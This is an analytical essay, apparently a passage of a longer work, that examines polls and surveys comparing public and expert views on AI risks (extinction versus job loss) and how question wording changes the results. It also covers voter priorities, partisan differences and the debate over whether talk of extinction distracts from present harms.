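In a poll for the magazine The Argument, Jain and colleagues found that 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% placed AI among their top two issues. In all, 25% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely and still left AI out of their top two.

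Those three figures suggest that expecting AI to end humanity made hardly any difference to whether a voter prioritized it. About 2% of voters both expected extinction and put AI in their top two priorities (27 − 25). That is roughly 7% of those who expected extinction (2 ÷ 27), compared with between 5% and 6% of everyone else (4 ÷ 73). Rounding makes these shares imprecise.

One explanation is that many people answer such questions casually. YouGov's smaller 2023 poll has several signs of this. A quarter of respondents thought an alien invasion was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, and 18% thought the human race was at least somewhat likely to end within ten years. More respondents were also concerned that AI (46%) or nuclear weapons (66%) would end humanity than were concerned that humanity would end at all (43%). YouGov attributes this to the conjunction fallacy, the mistake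 of judging a specific event more likely than a general one that includes it.

Disbelief can also play a limited part. A voter who thinks the warnings are a marketing stunt has no reason to make AI a priority, but she probably wouldn't tell a pollster that extinction is likely either. Disbelief explains the quarter of voters who call extinction likely but don't make AI a priority only if they don't believe their own answers, which is close to saying that they answered casually.

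Jain prefers the explanation that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI affecting their own lives. As evidence, he and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs point out that voters oppose banning automation in most industries but make exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, where workers are already most exposed to AI. Jain compares the situation with abortion before 2022, when the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade, the ruling that had protected access to it. Polls had shown that overturning Roe would be unpopular, but not how much it would hurt Republicans. Yank-Jacobs worries that it may take a crisis to make AI matter to voters in the same way.

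Distance in time explains indifference to extinction better than indifference to unemployment, because entry-level hiring has already fallen. But polls may count fear of unemployment under another issue. A graduate who blames AI for her failed job search could tell a pollster that her top issue is the economy. The 6% may therefore understate how much AI's effects on work influence votes. A typical list of issues has no such alternative for loss of control, so a voter who cares most about it would have to choose AI.

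Voters may also feel that their vote can't change anything. Ortutay and Sanders report that by the autumn, few Americans thought either party had an advantage in handling AI. In a Fox News (2026) poll from April, 51% of voters thought the Democrats would handle it better and 46% the Republicans, a difference within the margin of error. But in a survey from February and March, Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% of Americans, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Someone who wants more regulation but sees no clear plan from either candidate has good reason to choose between them on another issue, such as health care.

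The Argument's poll can't show which explanation is right, because casual answers, distance and helplessness would all weaken the link between expecting extinction and prioritizing AI. A pollster could test for helplessness by describing two candidates, only one of whom promises to regulate AI, and measuring how many votes the promise adds. If the promise didn't sway fearful voters, distance or casual answers would be the better explanation.

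In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, taken between 27 February and 3 March, 57% thought AI's downsides outweighed its benefits (Washington Times, 2026). Only 26% viewed AI favourably, the second-lowest rating of anything in the poll, after Iran at 8%.

### Parties, data centres and the midterms

Differences between the parties could give voters a clearer choice. How large these differences are depends on the question:

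| Question | Democrats or Harris voters | Republicans or Trump voters |
|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast (YouGov, May 2026) | 77% | 68% |
| At least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity (Politico, September 2026) | 70% | 60% |
| AI should be paused (Politico, September 2026) | 58% | 44% |
| AI's risks are very serious (YouGov, September 2026) | 53% | 29% |

Most supporters of both parties think AI is moving too fast and could be dangerous. They disagree more about how serious the risks are and whether to pause. The gap in concern about extinction is fairly new, since liberals and conservatives were about equally worried in 2023. One possible reason is that people take cues from politicians, and a Republican president opposes slowing AI down. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% of adults disapprove of how he handles the technology. If Democratic politicians promised in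 their campaigns to regulate AI, the issue might become more important to voters in both parties, but Republicans who now share the worry might start to see it as a Democratic cause.

Democrats and Republicans also differ in how much they worry about their own jobs. In its February–March survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 37% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans were very or somewhat worried that they could lose their job or some of their hours because of AI. These shares include people who don't work; among workers alone, they would be about 51% and 31%.

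Data centres were the most visible AI issue in the campaign for the November midterm elections. They had taken a prominent role in major races by early October, according to Ortutay and Sanders. Opposition had been strong since the spring, when 49% of Americans in the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey opposed building new data centres in their area and 21% supported it. Democrats opposed it by 57% to 17%, and Republicans by 38% to 28%.

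Opposition to a data centre is weak evidence of either of the two main concerns, because a resident may object to the noise or the electricity bills and have no view on whether AI will take her job or escape human control. An issue can also dominate a campaign without changing many votes, if both candidates take the same side or if the people who care most have already decided how to vote. Polls taken before the election therefore can't show whether jobs, data centres or fear of losing control changed votes in November. Researchers would need to find voters who switched candidates, or who would otherwise have stayed at home, and ask them which of the three was the reason.

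## Where experts and the public differ

Separate surveys of citizens and researchers can make the two groups look further apart than they are, because the questions differ. A few studies that asked both groups the same questions found a wide gap over AI's benefits and much less disagreement over which risks are worst. The public thought serious harm was more likely than experts did in one study, and less likely in another.

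### Outlook, jobs and personal benefit

The most detailed comparison is Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Pew surveyed a representative sample of 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and, between August and October, 1,013 AI experts living in the United States, drawn from the authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences. Some of the conferences covered business, policy or ethics, so not all of these experts build AI systems. Pew had no reliable figures on the make-up of the profession and so could not weight the experts' answers, which means the expert results describe only those who replied.

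Among experts, 56% thought AI would have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years and 15% a negative one. Among the public, 17% expected a positive effect and 35% a negative one. The gap was wider when people considered their own lives: 76% of experts but 24% of the public thought AI was more likely to benefit than harm them, and a third of the public weren't sure.

Experts were also less pessimistic about employment. While 64% of the public expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years, 39% of experts did, and 19% of experts expected more jobs. Doubt that AI can replace people doesn't explain experts' lower pessimism, since about half of them thought AI already drove better than professional drivers, compared with a fifth of the public, and 62% expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public. The public expected more job losses than experts did among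 teachers and doctors.

Experts were more pessimistic than the public on some subjects. About 61% of experts expected AI to have a negative effect on elections, compared with 50% of the public.

### Seven worries

Pew Research Center also asked both groups how concerned they were about seven problems. The table shows the percentage who were "extremely" or "very" concerned. Some figures are sums of two rounded percentages and may be off by a percentage point.

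| Worry | Experts | Public | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People getting inaccurate information from AI | 70 | 66 | −4 |
| AI being used to impersonate people | 65 | 78 | 13 |
| Misuse of personal information | 60 | 70 | 10 |
| Bias in AI's decisions | 55 | 55 | 0 |
| People not understanding what AI can do | 52 | 58 | 6 |
| Less connection between people | 37 | 57 | 20 |
| Job loss | 25 | 56 | 31 |

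Both groups have the same top three worries, but in a different order. Job loss ranks last among experts and second to last among the public, which is surprising because it ranked first in Anthropic's list of 20 harms a year later. But the public's four lowest worries are within three points of one another, so their order means little. The main difference is that many experts are relaxed about jobs and human connection, while a majority of the public is very worried about all seven problems.

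Among experts, 39% expected fewer jobs and 25% were very concerned about job loss, so at least 14% expected fewer jobs without being very concerned.

*Comparing general public views with expert opinions*, an older comparison by Imagining the Digital Future, also found agreement about the leading risk. Both Americans and a worldwide group of experts most often named privacy as an area where AI would do more harm than good by 2040. The experts were not a scientific sample.

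None of the seven worries Pew asked about concerns loss of control, so the table can't show whether experts and the public would rank it differently relative to job loss. In the closest question, Pew asked how likely AI was to "think on its own" within 20 years, and 40% of the public and 25% of experts considered this extremely or very likely. These answers don't measure whether respondents expect a loss of control, because a machine could think for itself and still do what people told it to.

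### Similar risks, different benefits

A 2025 study of 2,352 AI scientists, summarized by O'Donovan and colleagues, shows more clearly that experts and the public disagree mostly about AI's benefits. In it, Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard sorted scientists and members of the public by how much risk and benefit they saw in AI.

*Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (Bao, 2022) describes the questions in an earlier version of the study. Respondents rated how likely AI was to have each of ten effects, from 1 ("not at all likely") to 7 ("certain"). Five effects were good, such as improving people's health, and five were bad, such as displacing workers or giving some people too much power. The researchers then used a statistical method to group people with similar patterns of answers. Someone who thought AI would probably improve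 health and also displace workers would tend to fall into the "ambivalent" group, while someone who gave middling scores to everything would be "ambiguous".

| Group | Risks | Benefits | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | High | High | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | Medium | Medium | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | Low | High | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | High | Low | 9.5% | 25.3% |
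| Indifferent | Low | Low | 0.2% | 3.1% |

Twice as many scientists as members of the public saw both high risks and high benefits from AI (the ambivalent group). This gap seems to reflect different views of the benefits more than of the risks. About 50% of scientists and 47% of the public saw high risks (ambivalent plus sceptical), while 62% of scientists and only 26% of the public saw high benefits (ambivalent plus positive).

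In Bao's dissertation, scientists and the public both gave AI's five bad effects an average score of 4.6 out of 7, but scientists gave the five good effects an average of 4.8 and the public gave them 3.9. Both groups considered it almost equally likely that AI would displace workers (5.0 for scientists and 5.1 for the public). This is compatible with Pew's finding that experts are less pessimistic than the public about the number of jobs, because a person can expect AI to displace many workers and also expect new jobs to replace the old ones.

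These averages are more reliable than the group sizes, which depend on the statistical method. With the dissertation's method, 29% of the public fell in the ambivalent group, eight points more than in the 2025 article, though the scientists' share hardly changed. The data are also old. In the dissertation, members of the public answered in early 2020 and scientists in 2022, so neither group had used ChatGPT.

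### The same top three in Britain

For their London survey of AI researchers, O'Donovan and colleagues borrowed two closed-list questions from a 2023 survey of the British public by the Office for National Statistics. One asked how AI could have a negative impact on people's lives. Researchers and the public chose the same top three harms: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The public chose worse customer service as the fourth, while researchers chose less social interaction.

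The public and researchers differed sharply on the other list, which covered positive impacts. On that list, 36% of the public but fewer than 1% of researchers chose the option that AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives. On a separate question, 28% of the public and 9% of researchers thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits.

The London team surveyed researchers around the world, so nationality could have affected the comparison, but those based in Britain gave broadly similar answers to the rest. It is harder to rule out that researchers and the public understood the wording differently. A researcher might read "use of data without consent" and think of the text that companies collect to train models, while someone else might think of a leaked medical record. The two groups could then choose the same answer while worrying about different things.

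### How likely serious harm is

The public is more worried than experts about most of Pew's seven problems, but considers a major accident or attack less likely. In 2026, members of the public on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the chance of an AI-driven event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 at 35%, compared with 62% for the median expert and 70% for the median superforecaster.

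Pew's results point the other way. In 2024, 35% of the public thought it extremely or very likely that AI would cause "major harm to humans" within 20 years, compared with 20% of experts. (The matching figures of 35% are a coincidence.)

Several differences between the surveys could explain the reversal. Pew let respondents decide what counted as "major harm." Someone thinking of mass unemployment or the decline of human relationships could answer "very likely" to Pew and still consider an AI disaster that killed 50 people unlikely. An expert might reserve "major harm" for something far worse than 50 deaths, but recognize that one power grid failure could meet the forecasting panel's threshold. The surveys also asked different experts, and the panel answered almost two years later, after AI had become much more capable.

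It would therefore be wrong to say that the public generally overestimates AI's dangers or that experts generally play them down. These surveys also don't establish which group worries more about loss of control.

### Why the public is less optimistic

Distrust of AI companies can account for very little of the gap between experts and the public in worry about job loss. Pew Research Center found that 59% of the public and 55% of experts had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. If everyone who distrusted the companies were very worried about job loss and nobody else were, experts would be only four points less worried than the public. The actual gap is 31 points. The two groups also largely agree about regulation, with 58% of the public and 56% of experts more concerned that the government would do too little than too much.

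Most AI experts are men, which explains some of the gap in optimism between experts and the public, but not most of it. Among Pew's experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to be good for the country. Since the overall figure was 56%, about three-quarters of the experts must have been men. If half had been women, the figure would have been about 50%, still far above the public's 17%.

The effect of knowledge is harder to assess. Nearly all of the experts Pew surveyed had used a chatbot, compared with a third of the public. Yet experts were just as worried about bias and slightly more worried about inaccurate information, so familiarity doesn't simply make people calmer. Knowing how AI works may make some dangers look smaller and others larger. That would fit Field's survey of AI specialists, in which those who knew the safety literature tended to be more worried about losing control.

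Experience with AI does seem to matter within the public. *Trust, experience, and innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) found that Americans' concern about AI was associated with whether they had used a language model, their trust in science and their support for precaution. In Anthropic's survey, people who used AI at work every day were 16 percentage points less likely to worry about job loss than those who never did. Even if using AI caused that whole difference, the effect would be only about half the size of Pew's 31-point gap between experts and the public.

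*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* found that Americans' opinion of the people who develop AI did not improve between 2024 and 2025, although more people had started using the technology. The public's strongest concern was that AI would have unintended consequences. Most AI scientists in Bao's survey shared this concern, and their average agreement that there would be unintended consequences was 4.3 out of 5.

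None of these comparisons measured how exposed respondents' own jobs were, so they can't directly test whether experts worry less because their jobs are safer. In Pew's surveys, half of the experts expected fewer jobs for software engineers, an occupation close to their own, as did 48% of the public. This suggests that experts don't worry less because they think AI will spare their field, though they may be confident of finding other work. Education alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because Anthropic found that Americans with postgraduate degrees were more worried about job loss than those with a high school education or less.

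Income from AI could also make experts more optimistic. None of the surveys compared people by how much they earn from AI, but some compared company employees with university researchers. In Pew's survey, 39% of experts at private companies had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 60% of those at universities. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely to think the public worries too much about AI's risks.

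That could be self-interest, but people who already trust companies are also more likely to work for them. Researchers in firms were not more relaxed about everything. In the London survey, 9% of them named jobs as their greatest worry, compared with 7% of university researchers. University researchers are an imperfect comparison group, because their grants and careers may also depend on enthusiasm for AI.

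## How the wording of a question changes the ranking

Experts and the public both answer differently when a question is worded differently. The effect can be large enough to reverse the ranking of social disruption and loss of control, and it is separate from the dispute over response rates and from the differing thresholds for a catastrophe. Even AI researchers, most of whom work with probabilities, gave one set of answers that contradict each other.

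### A part larger than the whole

Grace and colleagues used three versions of their 2023 question about the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment.

| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

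Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could lead to extinction. An engineered pandemic is another. The third figure should therefore be no higher than the first, but its median is twice as high.

No individual researchers contradicted themselves, because each saw only one version of the question. The team assigned the versions at random, so the groups should have held similar views. Given how widely the answers varied, a difference of 3.2 points between the two means would arise by chance less than one time in 100. Smaller groups had also given medians of 5% and 10% in 2022.

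The medians make the gap look bigger than it is, because people tend to answer in round numbers. Of the 661 people asked about control, 51.4% gave a chance of at least 10%. If about ten of them had answered 5% instead, the median would have fallen below 10%.

One likely explanation is the conjunction fallacy, which YouGov also suspected in its polling of the public. The phrase "inability to control" suggests a story, which can make an outcome seem more likely than an abstract phrase like "future AI advances" does. Some researchers may also have thought the third version meant they should assume that people had lost control. Someone who sees a 25% chance of losing control, and a 20% chance of extinction if that happens, should answer 5% (0.25 × 0.2), but would answer 20% if they made that assumption.

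Whatever the reason, these answers can't show how much of the extinction risk researchers attribute to loss of control, because dividing one mean by the other gives 120%, and a share can't exceed 100%. The answers are still good evidence that the typical researcher gives a figure of several per cent rather than zero, which is the main claim AI Impacts makes about them.

Forecasts of dates were just as sensitive to wording. Some researchers estimated how many years it would take for high-level machine intelligence to become 50% likely, and their combined answer was 17 years. Others estimated its probability by set dates, and their answers implied that it would take 34 years to become 50% likely.

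### Per cent or "1 in X"

The most dramatic example is a survey of 912 college graduates, recruited online, by the team that ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the tournament. The team first asked the graduates for the per cent chance of various disasters by 2100. Their median answers fell between those of the superforecasters and the specialists.

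The team then asked the same group a different question, which listed about ten events with known odds, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

| Median answer | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | Extinction from any cause by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| In per cent | 2% (1 in 50) | 5% (1 in 20) |
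| As "1 in X", after the examples | 1 in 30 million | 1 in 15 million |

The second estimate for AI is 600,000 times lower than the first.

The team changed both the format and the examples at once, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. The format probably mattered, since *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally perceive "5%" as less risky than "1 in 20". Someone who wants to express "very unlikely" may therefore accept 1% but find 1 in 100 alarming, and so choose a much larger X in "1 in X".

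The examples also affected people's answers. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger describes a follow-up in which the team removed the least likely examples. Several people then chose the lowest odds still on the list. They may have had no particular number in mind and only wanted to say that the risk was tiny.

This doesn't prove that the lower estimates are better. Karger thinks most people have little feel for the difference between 1% and one in a million, and that examples could help. He tried this on his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, who guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to Karger's answer of 1 in 50,000. But researchers can check estimates of sting deaths against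 records, which they can't do for extinction.

Karger also recalls that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI but put the chance of extinction at about 15%. Someone who saw only that number would count her among the pessimists.

It is unclear whether AI researchers would change their answers as much as the public did. By September 2024, Karger's team had not tried the second method on specialists or superforecasters. Katja Grace argues in the AI Impacts FAQ that a researcher who believed the risk was one in a million would have entered 0% or 1%, not 5%. She adds that many respondents gave 10% or more, and that those who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher numbers.

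Her argument is good for the high answers but weaker for those near the median. The graduates could also have entered 0% or 1%, yet their median was 2%. The median can also fall sharply when only some people change their answers. Suppose five people answer 0%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 40%. If only the first three switch to 1 in 30 million or less, the median falls from 2% to 1 in 30 million or less, but the mean falls only from 10.6% to 10%. The experiment therefore casts more doubt on what a typical low answer means than on whether a minority is seriously worried.

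### Lists, blank spaces and deadlines

Pollsters who ask what could cause human extinction also get different answers depending on whether they list possible causes. YouGov (2023) let Britons choose up to three causes from a list, and 17% chose "robots/artificial intelligence", up from 7% in February 2022. *British public perception of existential risks* (Elsey and Moss, 2024), a study for the think tank Rethink Priorities, instead gave 1,452 British adults three blank spaces to write what they thought was most likely to cause extinction in the next 100 years. A language model sorted the answers, and the researchers checked the sorting by hand.

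| Cause of extinction | YouGov's list, 2023 | Open text, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war or weapons | 55% | 42% |
| Climate change | 38% | 58% |
| Pandemics | 29% | 37% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 20% | 25% |
| AI | 17% | 9% |

Most people filled all three blanks, whereas YouGov's respondents chose about two causes on average. That difference should have raised every figure in the open-text column, which makes the fall for AI more striking. Nuclear weapons also fell, but partly because many people wrote only "war", which the researchers counted separately. In all, 75% mentioned war or weapons of mass destruction.

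Elsey and Moss suggest that people may find extinction from AI plausible only once someone mentions it, or may worry about looking silly if they bring it up themselves. Timing could also have contributed, since YouGov ran its poll when the Center for AI Safety's statement was in the news. Open-text results vary too. A survey of 300 Americans, *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, gives a much higher figure in its title, but its author calls the method rough and doesn't consider the number very meaningful by itself.

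Both British questions were about extinction, so respondents couldn't weigh unemployment against loss of control. When YouGov looked at Britons' first thoughts about AI, 52% thought of everyday effects, such as those on jobs and society, and 17% thought of an apocalypse. This 17% is a different measure from the 17% who chose AI from the list.

The differences are even larger in two American polls from April 2023. The first two rows of the table come from YouGov, and the other three from Rethink Priorities (2023), which surveyed 2,444 adults.

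| Question about AI causing human extinction | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How concerned are you about it? | Very or somewhat concerned | 46% |
| How likely is it? | Very or somewhat likely | 44% |
| How likely is it within 50 years? | At least moderately likely | 22% |
| How likely is it within 10 years? | At least moderately likely | 9% |
| Which cause of extinction is most likely? | AI | 4% |

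A campaigner could correctly report that nearly half of Americans feared extinction from AI, and a sceptic that only one in 25 considered it the main threat. The drop from 22% to 9% shows the effect of the deadline. The drop from 44% to 22% is harder to interpret because Rethink Priorities both added a deadline and used different answer options.

"Concerned" is the vaguest word in the table. As Rethink Priorities points out, it can refer to how anxious people feel, as well as to how likely or severe they think a risk is. When Rethink Priorities asked about anxiety, only 28% said they worried at least a fair amount in daily life, even though the question covered all of AI's negative effects, not just extinction.

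### Questions about jobs vary just as much

The share of people who say they fear social disruption depends on wording in the same way. In August 2025, Reuters/Ipsos found that 71% of Americans were worried about permanent mass job losses. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a poll of 1,128 Americans that same month, found that 62% expected AI to destroy more jobs than it created. But in the YouGov poll, only 35% of those who weren't retired were very or fairly worried about their future career, and 22% of those with jobs were worried about their current one.

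The choice of figures can change which risk ranks first. Fear of unemployment leads by 16 points if we compare the 62% figure with YouGov's 2023 figure of 46% for fear of extinction. If we use the 22% figure for unemployment instead, fear of extinction leads by 24 points.

The first comparison is unfair because it compares an expectation with a worry, and the second because it compares a personal danger with one that threatens everybody. Comparing even two questions from the same poll can mislead. In the August 2025 poll, 16% chose AI as a likely cause of extinction, but respondents could pick only up to three causes from a list, while the jobs question didn't make them choose between AI and other causes.

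### One respondent, four answers

A person can give answers that seem to contradict each other without changing her mind. A bookkeeper in Leeds, for example, might take four surveys in the same week.

| Question | Her answer | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| How concerning are job losses and loss of control? | "Very concerning" for both | How likely and how bad each would be |
| What worries you about AI? (open text) | Job losses | What comes to mind first |
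| What is the chance that AI causes human extinction this century? | 5% | Likelihood alone |
| Which issue will decide your vote? | Prices | What she thinks the election could change |

Suppose a survey respondent scores the harm of widespread job losses at 10 and the harm of extinction at 1,000. She gives job losses a 60% chance and extinction a 5% chance, and she thinks extinction would happen only through AI escaping human control. The expected harm is 6 for job losses (0.6 × 10) and 50 for extinction (0.05 × 1,000). If she calls any expected harm above 5 "very concerning", both risks qualify.

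The respondent writes about jobs in the open-text survey because her firm replaced two of her colleagues with software last month, and she has thought about it every day since. She has never seen an AI system resist being switched off. Her 5% is the probability she used for the first answer.

A voter who chooses between parties by how they differ would vote on prices if she expected one to cut her household bills by £500 a year more than the other but saw no difference between their plans for AI. Many others would also vote on prices. In June 2026, 88% of British adults surveyed by the Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2026) named the cost of living as an important issue, and 38% thought AI brought more risks than benefits.

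The first survey would record her two concerns as a tie, the second would put disruption first, and the fourth would suggest that she didn't care much about either. None would show that, by her own scoring, the expected harm from extinction is about eight times that from job losses. Real respondents may be less coherent, but separate surveys can't show whether a respondent is coherent or careless.

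### What a better survey would ask

A fairer survey would ask the same people about both risks. It would start with an open-text question, before any list could suggest an answer, and then describe outcomes that are equally severe, have the same deadline, and differ only in their cause.

| Outcome in your country within ten years | Social disruption | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of workers lose their livelihoods for a year | Employers replace them with AI | AI agents that nobody can shut down disable their employers' computers |
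| A tenth of workers lose their livelihoods permanently | Employers replace them with AI, and no new jobs appear | AI agents take over their employers, and nobody can remove them |

Respondents would first estimate the chance of each outcome. In an experiment with 1,202 people, Mandel and Irwin (2023) found that numbers, with or without words, distinguished low probabilities from high ones better than words alone. An answer option could therefore read "very unlikely (1%, or 1 in 100)". The scale would need to go well below 1%. A random half of the sample could see examples of rare events first, to measure how much the examples changed the estimates.

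The pollster would ask about importance separately, for example by having respondents divide £100 of public money between preventing the two outcomes in each row. Someone might consider permanent job losses more likely under disruption but still give most of the money to preventing loss of control. Since the harm to workers is the same, she must have another reason, such as thinking that the precautions would work better or that losing control would lead to something worse. The pollster could ask for that reason, and would finally ask whether either risk would affect her vote.

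The survey could also ask for the total chance of an AI catastrophe and then have respondents divide it among misuse, accidents, loss of control and other causes. This would avoid the AI Impacts result, because no part could exceed the whole. But people may adjust their answers to look consistent when they see related questions together, so a randomly chosen comparison group should answer only one of them.

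These changes would make a survey longer and more expensive. Elsey and Moss ran their open-text study separately because the question would have taken too much time in Rethink Priorities' large regular survey. A pollster with room for only two changes should state how severe each outcome is and when it would happen.

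## Whether attention to one risk weakens concern about the other

Joy Buolamwini, whose Algorithmic Justice League campaigns against biased AI, warned in October 2023 that treating hypothetical existential harms as more important "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". A humanities scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* similarly said that vivid stories make AGI easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean it is the greatest risk.

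The distraction hypothesis combines three claims about discussion of extinction: that it makes people worry less about immediate harms, that it pushes those harms off the agenda of newspapers and legislatures, and that it draws money and staff away from work on them. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, an article about extinction might leave readers just as worried about deepfakes as before, but take the space the newspaper would have given to a story about biased hiring software.

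### What extinction headlines do to readers

The best evidence on individual worry comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which made it harder to fit them to the results.

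Participants in three groups read five headlines, each with a short opening text. One group's headlines presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another's described present dangers such as discrimination and misinformation, and the third's praised AI's benefits. A fourth group, the control, saw no headlines. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the content would differ between groups but the tone would not.

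In February, participants rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various harms. Hoes and Gilardi realized that this question might mix up how likely a harm was with how bad it would be, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. The June experiment used all three ratings. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating.

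| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made an AI catastrophe seem more plausible. An increase of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 in every 100 readers moving up one step on the five-point scale. Only the two increases in the first row and the February increase of 0.18 for immediate harms remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of hypotheses.

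Only the fall of 0.42 points supports the distraction hypothesis. It narrowly missed significance after the correction and didn't recur in June's larger sample. The June margin of error allows for a fall of up to about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale, but not much more. A simple average of the May and June results is a fall of about 0.16 points, so a slight effect is still possible.

Immediate harms also worried people more throughout. Whichever headlines they had read, participants in June considered AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones and more likely to do so, but expected the two to have about the same impact. University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* quotes Hoes as saying that talk of distant dangers does not "automatically" make people less alert to existing ones. "Automatically" is a sensible qualification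 because the experiments tested one brief exposure. Rating scales also allow people to become more worried about everything, whereas ranking questions force a choice. The first two experiments included ranking questions, but Hoes and Gilardi base their conclusion on the ratings.

The effects of a single text can fade quickly. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2024 experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some of them read a made-up political statement predicting that AI and automation would destroy jobs. The statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the groups no longer differed. Years of news coverage of extinction risk might have a more lasting effect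 than five headlines, but neither experiment can show that effect.

### Newspapers and legislatures

The Zurich experiments compared people who read extinction headlines with a control group that read nothing, so the headlines didn't displace other news. But an editor who runs a front-page story about extinction has to leave out another story. Blake Richards and three co-authors made a similar argument in the magazine Noema in 2023, pointing out that institutions have finite attention and that people take cues from one another about what deserves it. Their main worry was that AI would draw attention from problems such as climate change and pandemics.

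According to Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 59% of people agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 26% disagreed. Of those who disagreed, 36% (about 9% of everyone surveyed) said other priorities were more important, often mentioning climate change.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions one version of the distraction argument, in which talk of existential risk creates hype and investment that then distract from present harms. The paper offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and that faster development then made more people worry about existential risk. It also notes that AI companies have shown strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands.

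Governments' record in 2023 was mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued five months after the extinction statement, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes and workers' rights. But at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November, three of the four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and only one with democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organizers said existing national and international processes were better suited to present harms. That was a reasonable way to plan one summit, but it is also an example of what Buolamwini criticized.

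Some legislators have taken up the distraction hypothesis. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from threats such as cyberattacks and disinformation. The article objects that focusing on immediate harms also fails to capture what AI could do to the global South. For example, a British minister who stops thinking about extinction may turn to deepfakes of British politicians but still ignore disinformation in Kenya.

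Legislators have continued to act on present harms since then. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 essay by a technology entrepreneur, reports that California passed the first American state law on companion chatbots. Britain extended its Online Safety Act to chatbots after people used Grok to make intimate deepfakes. Warnings about extinction haven't stopped legislators from addressing such harms, although legislators might have done more without the warnings.

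The September 2026 review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* still describes the distraction hypothesis as contested. It contrasts Hoes and Gilardi's result with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential policy agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. Both could be right, because Hoes and Gilardi measured what readers think, and a government can neglect a problem its citizens still worry about.

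### Money and staff

Some groups that work on present harms received more money after the extinction statement than before it. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year, compared with $570,000 over five years, or $114,000 a year, in its 2021 grant. The foundation's grants to the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Alex Hanna works, rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms but did not say when they would spend it.

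A handful of grants is weak evidence. Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so the August decisions may reflect what the Ford Foundation cared about before the statement. Interest in AI was also growing so fast that every kind of AI group could have gained funding. If total funding doubled from $100 million to $200 million while the share for groups working on present harms fell from 60% to 40%, those groups would receive $80 million instead of $60 million. They would have lost money to the other cause only if they would otherwise have received more than $80 million, which nobody can observe.

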